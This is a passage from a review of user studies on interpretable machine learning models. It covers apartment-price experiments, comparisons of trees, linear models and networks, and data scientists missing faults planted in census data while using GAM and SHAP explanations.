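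The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Participants without a model made the best estimates. Among those with a model, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the prediction, yet those who saw the weights made larger errors (p < 0.001). Both results can hold only if some estimates fell outside the range between the sale price and the model's prediction, so the results for this apartment are weaker evidence than they first appear.

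The three-bathroom apartment has a different weakness. It was never sold, so there is no sale price to compare with the estimates. The researchers are confident that the model overpriced it, and few buyers would disagree. But the model can also price too low. It valued a real one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet at $878,000, which had sold for $1,170,000. People were probably right to go below $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, but it is unclear how far.

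### Guessing first

The 999 usable participants in the third experiment estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes (p = 0.34 for the two-bathroom apartment and 0.85 for the three-bathroom one). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already priced an apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed its strange layout.

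That may be right, but the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in other ways. Participants in the third experiment never had to guess what the model would predict. They also practiced without the model, on three apartments instead of ten.

The planned comparison again found no significant difference in weight of advice, which was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.2). But weight of advice was also 0.64 for the visible eight-feature model and only 0.55 for the hidden two-feature one, and an analysis of all four groups in the appendix of the published version (2021) shows a clear effect of displaying the weights (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, the same kind of analysis had instead found that people who saw the weights departed slightly more from the predictions (p = 0.016). Displaying the weights may therefore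 have some influence on how closely people follow a model, but it is small and its direction isn't consistent.

A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions under the label "Human Expert". This group followed the predictions about as closely (weight of advice 0.61) as people who knew they came from a model.

A small pilot for this experiment found a benefit of simple models that the main measures don't capture. In the pilot, people saw the model after each estimate instead of at the end. Those with the visible two-feature model soon made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently learned roughly how much a bathroom and a square foot were worth, and used this to price the next apartment themselves. This would usually help with ordinary apartments, though people who learn a model's rules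 this way presumably learn its mistakes too.

### Warning people about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a message beside the unusual apartments, which pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into consideration. The researchers again left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. They also added a second invented apartment, which squeezed three bathrooms into 350 square feet. The average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

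| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| Weights shown, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Weights hidden, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Weights shown, message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weights hidden, message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price for both apartments than those who didn't, as before (p < 0.001). With the message, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = 0.1), so the message may have removed all of the effect or only part of it.

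The message lowered people's estimates whether or not they could see the weights. For the larger apartment, estimates fell by $160,000 among people who saw the weights and by $50,000 among those who did not. Hiding the weights was less effective than telling people to look at the bathrooms.

### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results mainly to information overload. A visible model fills the screen with numbers, and people busy with them may overlook something strange about the apartment. The published version specifies that overload here means too much to look at rather than too much to hold in memory.

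They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed that it would price the three-bathroom apartment high. Those who couldn't seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and may have stuck near that figure. But the fourth experiment removed the guess and the difference remained, so anchoring on it can't be the whole explanation.

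The message in the fourth experiment supports the overload explanation, as do some results that the researchers looked for only afterwards. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights, the most crowded display, were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed the model least on ordinary apartments, and made the least accurate estimates. They lost only a little accuracy, at most about $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

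Information overload explains the main result less well. If too many numbers caused people to miss the three-bathroom mistake, they should have missed it more often with eight weights on the screen than with two. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment. The effect still appeared in that experiment, where the screen showed only two weights and one subtraction.

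People may instead have found the formula convincing. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can follow how the model arrived at $1.5 million, and may therefore believe the price. If they saw only the total, they would have to ask whether such an apartment could be worth that much. The message would help under either explanation, because it told people what was wrong as well as where to look. The experiments recorded only people's answers, so they don't show whether participants overlooked the bathrooms or noticed them and accepted the price anyway. Asking participants to think aloud or tracking their eye movements might show which happened.

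The researchers' practical suggestions don't depend much on which explanation is right. They propose warning people when a case is unusual, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment directly supports the warnings. Hiding the weights is untested, and people who choose to look at them may be the ones who would have checked the apartment carefully anyway.

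### Reading too much into an easy explanation

There is separate evidence that people draw unsupported conclusions from explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave four explanations of a model that predicted whether a patient was at high risk of a disease to 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model was a logistic regression with seven features for half of the participants and a decision tree with three for the other half.

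One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. Another was a plot of how the prediction would change if two of the patient's measurements changed. The third was a counterfactual, for example that the patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. The last was the model itself, shown as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.

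After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows that the model relies heavily on glucose, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement that it settles |
|---|---|
| Plot of two measurements | 85% |
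| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the statements that could not be inferred. They recognized 39% of these as impossible to infer after seeing a counterfactual explanation, and significantly fewer after each of the other three explanations. When shown the bar chart or the model itself, people who drew an unjustified conclusion were more confident than people who correctly said they couldn't tell.

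Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading, since people found the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand and often over-interpreted them. Their figures only partly support this. People found the model itself hard to understand, yet they over-interpreted it about as often as the plot and the bar chart, with no significant difference in the main analysis. Most of the pattern comes from the counterfactuals, which people found difficult but over-interpreted less. Each explanation also came with only one statement of each kind, so the wording may explain some of the differences.

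A firmer result is that, with all four explanations, people were better at understanding what the explanation showed than at noticing what it left out. Doing well on the first task did not make someone significantly better at the second. Most tests of simulatability check only whether people can read a model correctly, so they would miss this problem.

Participants understood explanations of the tree and of the logistic regression about equally well, but they over-interpreted the tree more. Since the tree used fewer than half as many features, this is some evidence against the view that smaller models are safer. Many participants assumed that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important. A reader could make the same mistake with the loan tree, which tests for missed payments before bankruptcy.

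An apartment buyer would make this mistake if they saw "$350,000 per bathroom" and concluded that a third bathroom really is worth that much. But Xuan and colleagues did not ask anyone to make a decision with the model, so their study can't show that over-interpretation kept people close to the wrong price.

### Later studies and the limits of the apartment experiments

In most later experiments, too, showing a model's workings made little difference to how well people predicted. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants forecast the demand for rental bikes with either a readable model, which had a plot for each feature, or a black box. Their average error was 108.75 with the readable model and 115.90 with the black box, but the difference was not significant. Like the apartment buyers, participants rarely did better than the model alone.

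People may care more about a model's record than its workings. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports an experiment in which interpretability did not robustly increase trust, while telling people how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. In the first two apartment experiments, all participants who were given a model saw ten of its predictions next to the real prices before the test began. After seeing how accurate it was, they may have had little reason to let the formula change their minds. Showing the weights could matter more when a model is new and nobody knows how well it performs.

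*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied decision makers at a large fashion company. They were more likely to accept advice from an uninterpretable model than from an interpretable one, Brown reports in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. This suggests that transparency had a weak effect on online participants not only because they had nothing at stake. The result also goes further than that of the apartment experiments, in which people followed readable and hidden models about equally.

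Experiments can also hide facts about the case rather than the model's workings. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes another experiment on house prices, in which people could either rely on an AI's estimate or make their own. Errors tended to be larger when three of the home's ten features were hidden. In the apartment experiments everyone saw all eight features, so people with the two-feature model knew things about each apartment that the model didn't use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that some may have distrusted the model for that reason, and might have followed it more closely if they had known that the other six features added almost nothing to its accuracy. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which corrected for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants could easily have taken this weight for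 a mistake.

The finding about mistakes rests on very few cases. Each participant saw two unusual apartments, and the four experiments used only three different ones in total. In every case the model's price was too high, and for the same reason. Visible weights might well help people catch mistakes that the weights make obvious, such as a plus sign where any buyer would expect a minus, as they helped the researchers who reread the pneumonia data. The experiments also used only linear models, so they don't show what people would do with a visible tree or rule list.

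All the participants were lay people doing a short task for a small payment. The only sign of what more experienced readers might do comes from the researchers themselves, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights. They noticed that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the size of the home, and worked out where that would make its predictions wrong.

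## Experiments that compare types of model

Some studies have given people several types of model and compared how well they could work with each, whereas the apartment experiments used only linear models.

Some types differ only in layout. Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), the experiment with inexperienced users in which larger models slowed people down. A decision table lists the conditions in rows and has a column for each combination that matters. The bank that refuses a loan to anyone who has missed a payment or gone bankrupt could set out its policy like this:

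| Missed a payment? | Yes | No | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt? | Either | Yes | No |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Lend |

The same policy can also be written as a tree with three paths or a list of three rules. Since all these formats can express the same decisions, any difference in how well people use them would come from the layout, which a count of rules or nodes doesn't measure. Students who compared models in Allahyari and Lavesson's study found trees more understandable than rules.

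### Doing a model's calculations by hand

Other types of model differ in the work they require, and Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had people do that work in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each participant used a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a few units, in random order. The features were invented and had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The data were simple enough for all three models to classify every test case correctly.

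Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for each multiplication, added up the results, and converted the total into a probability with a formula that they could paste into a search engine. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with a page for each layer. After working out the model's yes-or-no answer, participants had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly. This time they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in.

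| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did significantly better with the tree than with either of the other models. On the original input, they did about equally well with the logistic regression and the network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar. On the changed input, they did better with the logistic regression than with the network, where their answers were no better than chance. They also spent much less time on the changed input, so they were probably not repeating the whole calculation. The changed input is therefore the better test of whether someone understands how a model behaves, since a person can fill in a worksheet correctly without learning anything from it.

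Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of complexity that would work for every type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to produce one prediction. In a tree, each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The final prediction takes two more. The estate agent's two-test tree would therefore take eight operations to price a home, and a path with ten tests would take 32. Unlike the number of nodes or weights, this count can be used to compare a tree with a formula. It also measures the work needed for one case, which Lipton distinguished from the size of the whole model.

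People took longer on models that needed more operations. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for the other models. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. But no other type of model in the study was that large, and the operation counts for logistic regression and networks did not overlap. The experiment therefore can't show whether people struggled with the networks because they were networks or because they required so much arithmetic.

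These results support the usual view that trees and linear models are easier to follow than networks, even tiny ones. They fit less well with the usual ranking of linear regression above trees, because people did much better with trees. Comparing a number with a threshold is easier than multiplying five pairs of numbers and adding the results.

### A test with people from schools and real estate

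Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, reached a very different conclusion with models that a public agency might use. One used data on 1,044 students in Portugal to predict who would fail their final year of high school, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of students. The other used data on about 21,600 home sales in King County, Washington, to predict which homes would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which quarter of the homes to inspect.

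For each setting the researchers recruited 168 people from the relevant industry, either school education or the renting and leasing of real estate. There were four systems:

- a random forest
- the same forest with SHAP charts for individual predictions
- a linear regression, with its formula and the cut-off for a "yes"
- a decision tree, with its diagram

Each participant used one version of the forest and one of the glassbox models, in random order. For each system they answered two questions, one per task. They had to say how the system would classify a particular student or home, and then, for another case, which feature was most important to the system overall. They also filled in two short questionnaires, one about how well they thought they understood the system and one about how confusing they found it.

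People's performance on the two tasks did not differ significantly between the forest and the glassbox models. For predicting the system's output, the p-value was 0.30 in both settings. For naming the most important feature, it was 0.09 for students and 0.11 for homes. But people found the glassbox models more confusing in both settings (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001), and people in the housing study felt that they understood them less well (p = 0.014). These results contradict Bell and colleagues' statement in their discussion that none of the four measures showed a difference.

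People had particular trouble identifying the most important feature in a tree. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression named the home's grade, as did 75 of the 88 who saw the forest with SHAP. Those who saw the tree were divided between living area (30 people), size above ground (24) and grade (20), so at most 39% of them can have been right. Many chose the feature at the root or one at the end of a branch, even though the instructions had explained feature importance and shown them the ranking. Xuan and colleagues' participants also mistook the feature at the root for the most important one. A feature used once at the root can matter less overall than one used several times further down.

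Bell and colleagues think that extra information confused people, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blamed information overload in the apartment experiments. In the education study, 53% of people reported being confused with linear regression, 38% with the forest with SHAP, 27% with the tree and 20% with the plain forest. Confused participants were also worse at predicting what the system would do, except with the plain forest. This fits the overload explanation, but the experiment didn't control who was confused. People who found the task difficult for other reasons would also report more confusion and give more wrong answers.

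How often people were confused also did not match the division between black boxes and glassbox models. The same forest confused people more often with SHAP charts than without them, and the tree confused fewer people than the forest with charts.

### How accurate the models were

Bell and colleagues measured accuracy both as the share of all cases that a model classified correctly and as precision among the quarter of cases that it ranked highest. Precision matters more to an agency that can act on only a quarter of the cases. If assessors inspect the homes at the top of the list, precision is the share of those homes that are worth $645,000 or more. An asterisk marks the models that participants used.

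| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Homes: accuracy | Homes: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest* | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression* | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree* | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box and the best glassbox model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. All the models' results on the student data are somewhat inflated, because the data included absences and failures from the same year the models were predicting. For homes, the boosted trees had a clear advantage in precision. Out of every 100 homes inspected on their predictions, about 85 would be expensive, compared with 78 for the decision tree.

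Bell and colleagues conclude from these results that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. But participants did not see the boosted trees. The forest they saw had the same precision as linear regression for students and as the tree for homes. The study therefore does not show that people understood the more precise model just as well.

### What the missing difference can and cannot establish

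A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Each participant answered only one question per task for each system, which gave about 160 answers each for the forest and the glassbox models in each setting. The study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points.

Averaging the tree with the linear regression, and the two versions of the forest with each other, also hid differences between the systems. In the housing study, people were significantly better at predicting what the tree would do than what the linear regression (p = 0.002) or the plain forest (p < 0.001) would do. They did slightly better with the forest and its SHAP charts than with the tree, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). In the education study, no system differed significantly from the tree on this task.

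The forest was not entirely a black box to participants either, because every system came with a ranking of its features by overall importance. In the tasks for the plain forest, darker rows marked more important features, so people could find the most important one by looking for the darkest row. The comparison was therefore between a forest with a short summary and a glassbox model with the same summary plus a diagram or formula. For these tasks, the diagram or formula often added little and sometimes hindered participants.

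The question about the most important feature was also ambiguous. Participants were shown one student or home but asked about the system as a whole, and some answered for the case in front of them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and think it made people's understanding look worse than it was. The mistake would have made little difference with SHAP, because the feature at the top of a single chart was almost always the most important one overall.

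Participants could also draw on what they knew about schools or homes. A teacher who sees a low first-year grade might expect the model to predict failure without understanding anything about the model. Bell and colleagues compare this to knowing what a television does without knowing how it produces the picture. Such knowledge is often enough for ordinary cases, but it is less useful when a model does something a sensible person would not expect, as one did with the three-bathroom apartment. The study did not test such cases separately.

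### Ratings by medical students

Herm and colleagues asked medical students, as future users of medical software, how good they thought different models' explanations were. About 100 students rated explanations for each of two problems, predicting heart disease from 13 features of a patient (using data on 303 patients) and finding tumors in 3,762 brain scans. Each student saw an example of the explanation that each type of model could provide without a separate explanation method, and rated it from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The students did not know how accurate the models were.

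| Model | Heart: median rating | Heart: accuracy | Brain: median rating | Brain: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

Contrary to the usual chart, the students rated the forest above linear regression on both problems, and the forest's ratings did not differ significantly from the tree's. Herm and colleagues describe three groups, with trees and forests rated highest, the models that display weights in the middle, and networks lowest.

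The forest contained 100 trees, but the students did not see them all. Herm and colleagues suggest that this explains the forest's rating, since the students were judging a display that looked much like a single decision tree. The network's rating is just as hard to interpret, because a network has no display of its own and the students had nothing to rate.

A second experiment shows how much the display matters. Another 98 medical students rated explanations of the same network's answers about brain scans. With no explanation, the median rating was again 2. It rose to 6 when the display either highlighted the part of the scan that had led to the answer or showed similar scans with the network's answers for them. Highlighting what the network responded to in general raised it only to 3. The ratings of 6 are well above the 4 that the decision tree received for the same kind of scans, though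 from different students.

All of these numbers measure how satisfied people were. Herm and colleagues did not test whether the students could predict what a model would do or notice its mistakes, and their comparison of the displays did not consider how faithfully each one described the network. The brain scan results show that people can rate explanations highly even when the model is of little use. The decision tree was right for 58% of the scans, while always answering "no tumor" would have been right for 55%. The tree had learned very little, yet its explanations tied for the highest rating. Linear regression did worse than always answering "no tumor" and still received a 3.

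### Rules or weights

A decision tree or a linear formula can also be used to explain another model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each task. They described each network's overall behavior with either a decision tree (rules) or a linear formula (weights). Earlier studies they review had conflicting results on which helps people more.

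The researchers recruited 340 people and turned away another 300 who failed a few questions about how to read the displays. Some participants saw rules, some saw weights, and some saw a mixture. They had to predict the network's answer in 40 cases, and learned the right answer each time. The explanation was visible in some of these cases and hidden in others. In another 40 cases, they had to change one feature so that the network would change its answer. Both explanations matched the network in 90% of the study's cases, so even someone who followed them perfectly would have made some mistakes.

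On the mushroom data, when people could see the explanation, those with rules predicted 79% of the answers correctly and those with weights 66%. On the wine data, when the explanation was hidden, accuracy was higher for weights (72%) than for rules (64%). Hiding the rules significantly reduced accuracy on both data sets, by 15 percentage points for mushrooms and 11 for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

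Interviews with 24 students suggest why. With the rules in view, students followed the path. When the rules were out of view, they had to remember which feature came next and its threshold, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Students who had seen weights could often forget the numbers and remember only which features pushed the answer in which direction. That was usually enough to judge a wine's quality, since the features had fairly linear effects. The effects were less linear for mushrooms, which suits a tree better, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

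On wine, people also changed the network's answer more often with weights (44% of attempts) than with rules (27%), while on mushrooms there was no significant difference. With a weight, the reader can work out how far to move a feature. In the estate agent's linear formula, for example, raising the price by 30,000 takes another 10 square meters. A tree gives a threshold to cross, but this tree only approximated the network, so crossing its threshold did not always change the network's answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran a computer simulation of how people reason with these displays, in which crossing thresholds worked very badly for wine. The low score for rules may therefore reflect how well this tree described the network more than how well people understand trees.

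The size of the explanation (a depth of two or three for trees, three or six weights for formulas) had no significant effect. The apartment experiments found that people predicted the output of a two-feature model better than that of an eight-feature one, but those models differed more in size. The newer study also had only about 28 people for each combination of data set, type of explanation and size, so it could have missed a modest effect.

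### Several curves or a set of heat maps

A basic GAM can't show that the effect of one feature depends on another, which is why the pneumonia model also had heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing several curves for a feature instead, with a simple condition that determines which one applies. In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 to the predicted number of rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. In the version with heat maps, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps.

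Twenty-five people, about half of whom rated themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning or data analysis, answered two questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with the heat maps (p < 0.05). Most of the difference came from the question about how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with the curves and 12% with the heat maps. On the other question, the figures were 68% and 56%. The overall gap was wider among the 13 more experienced people, at 65% against 31%.

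However, everyone answered the questions about the curves first, after five practice questions on the same kind of plot. They had no practice questions on heat maps and may have been tired by the time they reached them, though having already thought about similar questions could have helped. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of the plots. It also had only 25 people and two questions for each type of model, so its result is best treated as a reason to run a larger test.

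The model with several curves is also somewhat less accurate than the one with heat maps. On the bike data, the typical error was 100 rentals for a basic GAM, 62 for the model with several curves and 55 for the one with heat maps. The version with heat maps was clearly more accurate on eight of the 14 data sets on which the models predicted quantities. Adding conditions reduces the error but also adds curves. At the next level of detail, the hour has eight curves, which the paper acknowledges are too many to read at a glance.

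### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about black boxes comes from how the researchers displayed them:

| Study | Black box | What people saw of it | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Small neural network | Every calculation, on worksheets | Worst |
| Bell and colleagues | Random forest | A ranking of features, with or without SHAP charts | No significant overall difference |
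| Herm and colleagues | Neural network | Nothing at first, then several kinds of explanation | Rated from 2 to 6 |

A full set of calculations is faithful but overwhelming, while a ranking is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything about how the model reaches an answer. Neither study shows how understandable a network or a forest is in general. To separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the display, researchers would have to show several models in the same way and the same model in several ways. Bell and colleagues partly did this by adding SHAP charts to the forest for half of the comparison.

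The results for trees and linear models conflict less once the tasks are taken into account. People tended to do well with a tree when they could see it and had to follow a single case, as with the invented data, the homes and the mushrooms. They did badly at naming a tree's most important feature and remembering its thresholds. With linear models they were better at naming the most important feature, which has a visible weight, and at working from memory, but often worse at predicting a single answer. A ranking of model types that didn't specify the task would leave out these differences. Barceló and colleagues found a similar split in the questions that computers can answer quickly.

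The participants also differed. People in the worksheet study had to be comfortable with arithmetic, and the comparison of rules and weights excluded nearly half of those who applied because they could not read the displays. Among the medical students who rated the heart models, 44% had no experience with AI, and Herm and colleagues suspect that some did not understand the displays of weights. A statistician who reads regression tables every week might rate them differently. But in the study of bike rentals, people with more expertise were no better at reading the heat maps.

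That small study was the only one of these experiments that set out to recruit people who build or check models for a living. The teachers and medical students stood in for people who would receive a model's predictions, and they spent a few minutes with models that someone else had chosen. A data scientist has longer to study a model and can run it on new cases, but also has to decide whether something odd in a plot comes from a fault in the data, a fault in the model or a fact about the world.

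## Observing data scientists as they use interpretability tools

To learn how data scientists make sense of an odd plot, researchers have to watch them at work. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) gave 12 data scientists at Microsoft an interface for reading GAMs and asked them to think aloud. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a data set and counted how many of the faults data scientists noticed. Rich Caruana, who had led the later work on the pneumonia data, co-authored both papers.

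### What data scientists ask of a model

Before building anything, Hohman and colleagues interviewed four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners. Their slides give the prompt, which was what these people would ask a model if they could ask it anything. Hohman and colleagues sorted the answers into six kinds of question, with house prices as the example:

- why this house has this price
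- how two houses differ
- what another bedroom would do to the price
- which other houses are similar
- where the model is likely to be wrong
- which features matter most overall

A short formula makes some of these questions easy to answer, such as the effect of another bedroom. Others require the data as well as the model. Nobody can find similar houses by reading a formula, even a short one, and it is hard to tell where a model is unreliable without knowing where the data are sparse.

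Hohman and colleagues chose a GAM as a compromise because they wanted a model that was accurate enough for real use but that people with average math skills could view as a whole and examine feature by feature. They considered linear regression and decision trees too inaccurate, and neural networks too hard to analyze in this way.

The interface has three linked parts. One shows the curve for each feature, with a histogram underneath of how many houses fall in each part of the feature's range. Another is a waterfall chart, which starts from the average prediction and adds or subtracts each feature's contribution until it reaches the predicted price. The third is a table of the data. In one example, the model predicts similar prices for two houses in Ames, Iowa, $190,606 and $188,620, but for different reasons. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, and the second has a rating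 of 6, which subtracts $14,340. The other features offset most of that difference.

The researchers invited 200 people at random. Of these, 33 replied and 12 data scientists took part. Half of the 12 had only a year's experience with machine learning. In a 90-minute session, each explored two models, such as one that predicted house prices from 13 or 36 features and one that predicted heart disease. GAMs were new to them, but they were all able to answer the prepared questions, about ten for each model. This suggests that people can learn to use a fairly large GAM quickly if they have good software. But the study included no other type of model or interface for comparison, and the models contained no deliberate mistakes.

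Participants kept forming theories about the data as they worked and were eager to explain what they saw without first asking whether it was correct. Hohman and colleagues thought this could cause trouble, but they did not design their study to measure how much.

### Simplicity for one audience, completeness for another

Nearly every participant described using explanations to tell other people, usually those who wanted to deploy a model, which features were predictive. One said that "different audiences require different explanations". Another, who often presented reports, said she had to work out what to emphasize and what to minimize, but also had to "always lay out everything". How she balanced simplicity and completeness depended on her audience.

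People often look only at the top few features, but one participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a waterfall chart sometimes added up to a sizable part of the prediction. If thirty minor features each added $500 to a house's price, for example, a summary of the top five features would leave $15,000 unexplained. A data scientist checking the model should probably care about that, even if a manager might not.

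Some participants used simple models for purposes other than explaining a final product. One started each project with them to get to know the data, then moved to more complex models. Another's team first ran a rule-based model as a set of checks, then sent the cases that passed to a complex model for prediction.

Preferences also varied with experience. Participants with one to three years tended to prefer explanations of single predictions, those with three to five years preferred the curves, and the most experienced moved between the two. Only two participants had more than five years, so this pattern is tentative.

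### Faults planted in census data

Kaur and colleagues tested whether such explanations help data scientists find real problems. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, and listed six common problems. They built these problems into a task with data from the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists worked through the task while the researchers watched.

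| Problem | How it came up in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The researchers set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Change over time | They asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | They used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | They included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
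| Arbitrary bins | They grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Debugging from few cases | They asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Analysts often fill in a missing value with the average, which can distort what a model learns. Suppose the data include 1,000 people aged 38, of whom 300 are high earners. If an analyst enters the average age, 38, for another 1,000 high earners whose ages are missing, 1,300 of the 2,000 people recorded as 38 are high earners, and their share rises from 30% to 65%. The model learns that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and the plot for age has a spike there. The redundant education features cause a less visible problem. The model can divide the influence of education between them, so each looks less important than education really is.

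Six participants used a GAM, and five used SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model. The two models were about equally accurate on test data, at .907 and .904. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to use both tools on the same model, but computing SHAP explanations for the GAM was not feasible. Each participant got a notebook with the data, the model and the charts, along with a printed tutorial.

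### What the eleven participants noticed

The researchers scored generously, giving credit for a problem if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or merely said it needed more tests. Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average.

The average also makes the tools look more helpful than they were. Participants could answer the questions about change over time and debugging without seeing anything wrong in a chart, and these two questions account for 18 of the 29 successes. The other four problems were faults in the data, and the eleven participants found them only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

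The recordings show how people missed the faults. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same answer as SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same faulty data, so matching SHAP's result didn't show that the ages were right.

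Kaur and colleagues call this misuse, meaning relying too heavily on a tool. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One supposed that SHAP "must be doing something right". Two others largely gave up on their tool, one because it showed charts without interpreting them and the other because the SHAP scores were confusing.

This result counts against the view that a glassbox model protects people from mistakes. Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they may not match the model, but a GAM's curves are the model, and the spike was visible in them. Participants didn't need special knowledge to notice the problem, as the readers of the pneumonia rules did, because most adults would doubt that people earn far more at 38 than at 37 or 39. Yet the GAM user quoted above read the curve correctly and did not question it.

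### The survey of 197 data scientists

Eleven people are too few to compare two tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey. They collected 253 responses through company mailing lists and social media, and kept 197 after removing gibberish and copied answers. Participants saw the same data, models and charts, but could not run their own code.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use the GAM or SHAP. They also randomly gave about half of the participants manipulated charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. If people accepted explanations merely because there were charts, the manipulation would make no difference.

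GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort. All three differences were significant with both normal and manipulated charts. This is the best evidence from data scientists in favor of the glassbox model. But the GAM software ranks the features' contributions to a prediction, while SHAP's chart crowds them along a single line, and one of the eleven observed participants asked whether reading it required calipers. A better chart of the same SHAP values might narrow the gap.

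The survey also asked people to say what the axes of each chart meant. The answers about the score axis, for both tools together, were poor:

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One feature | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
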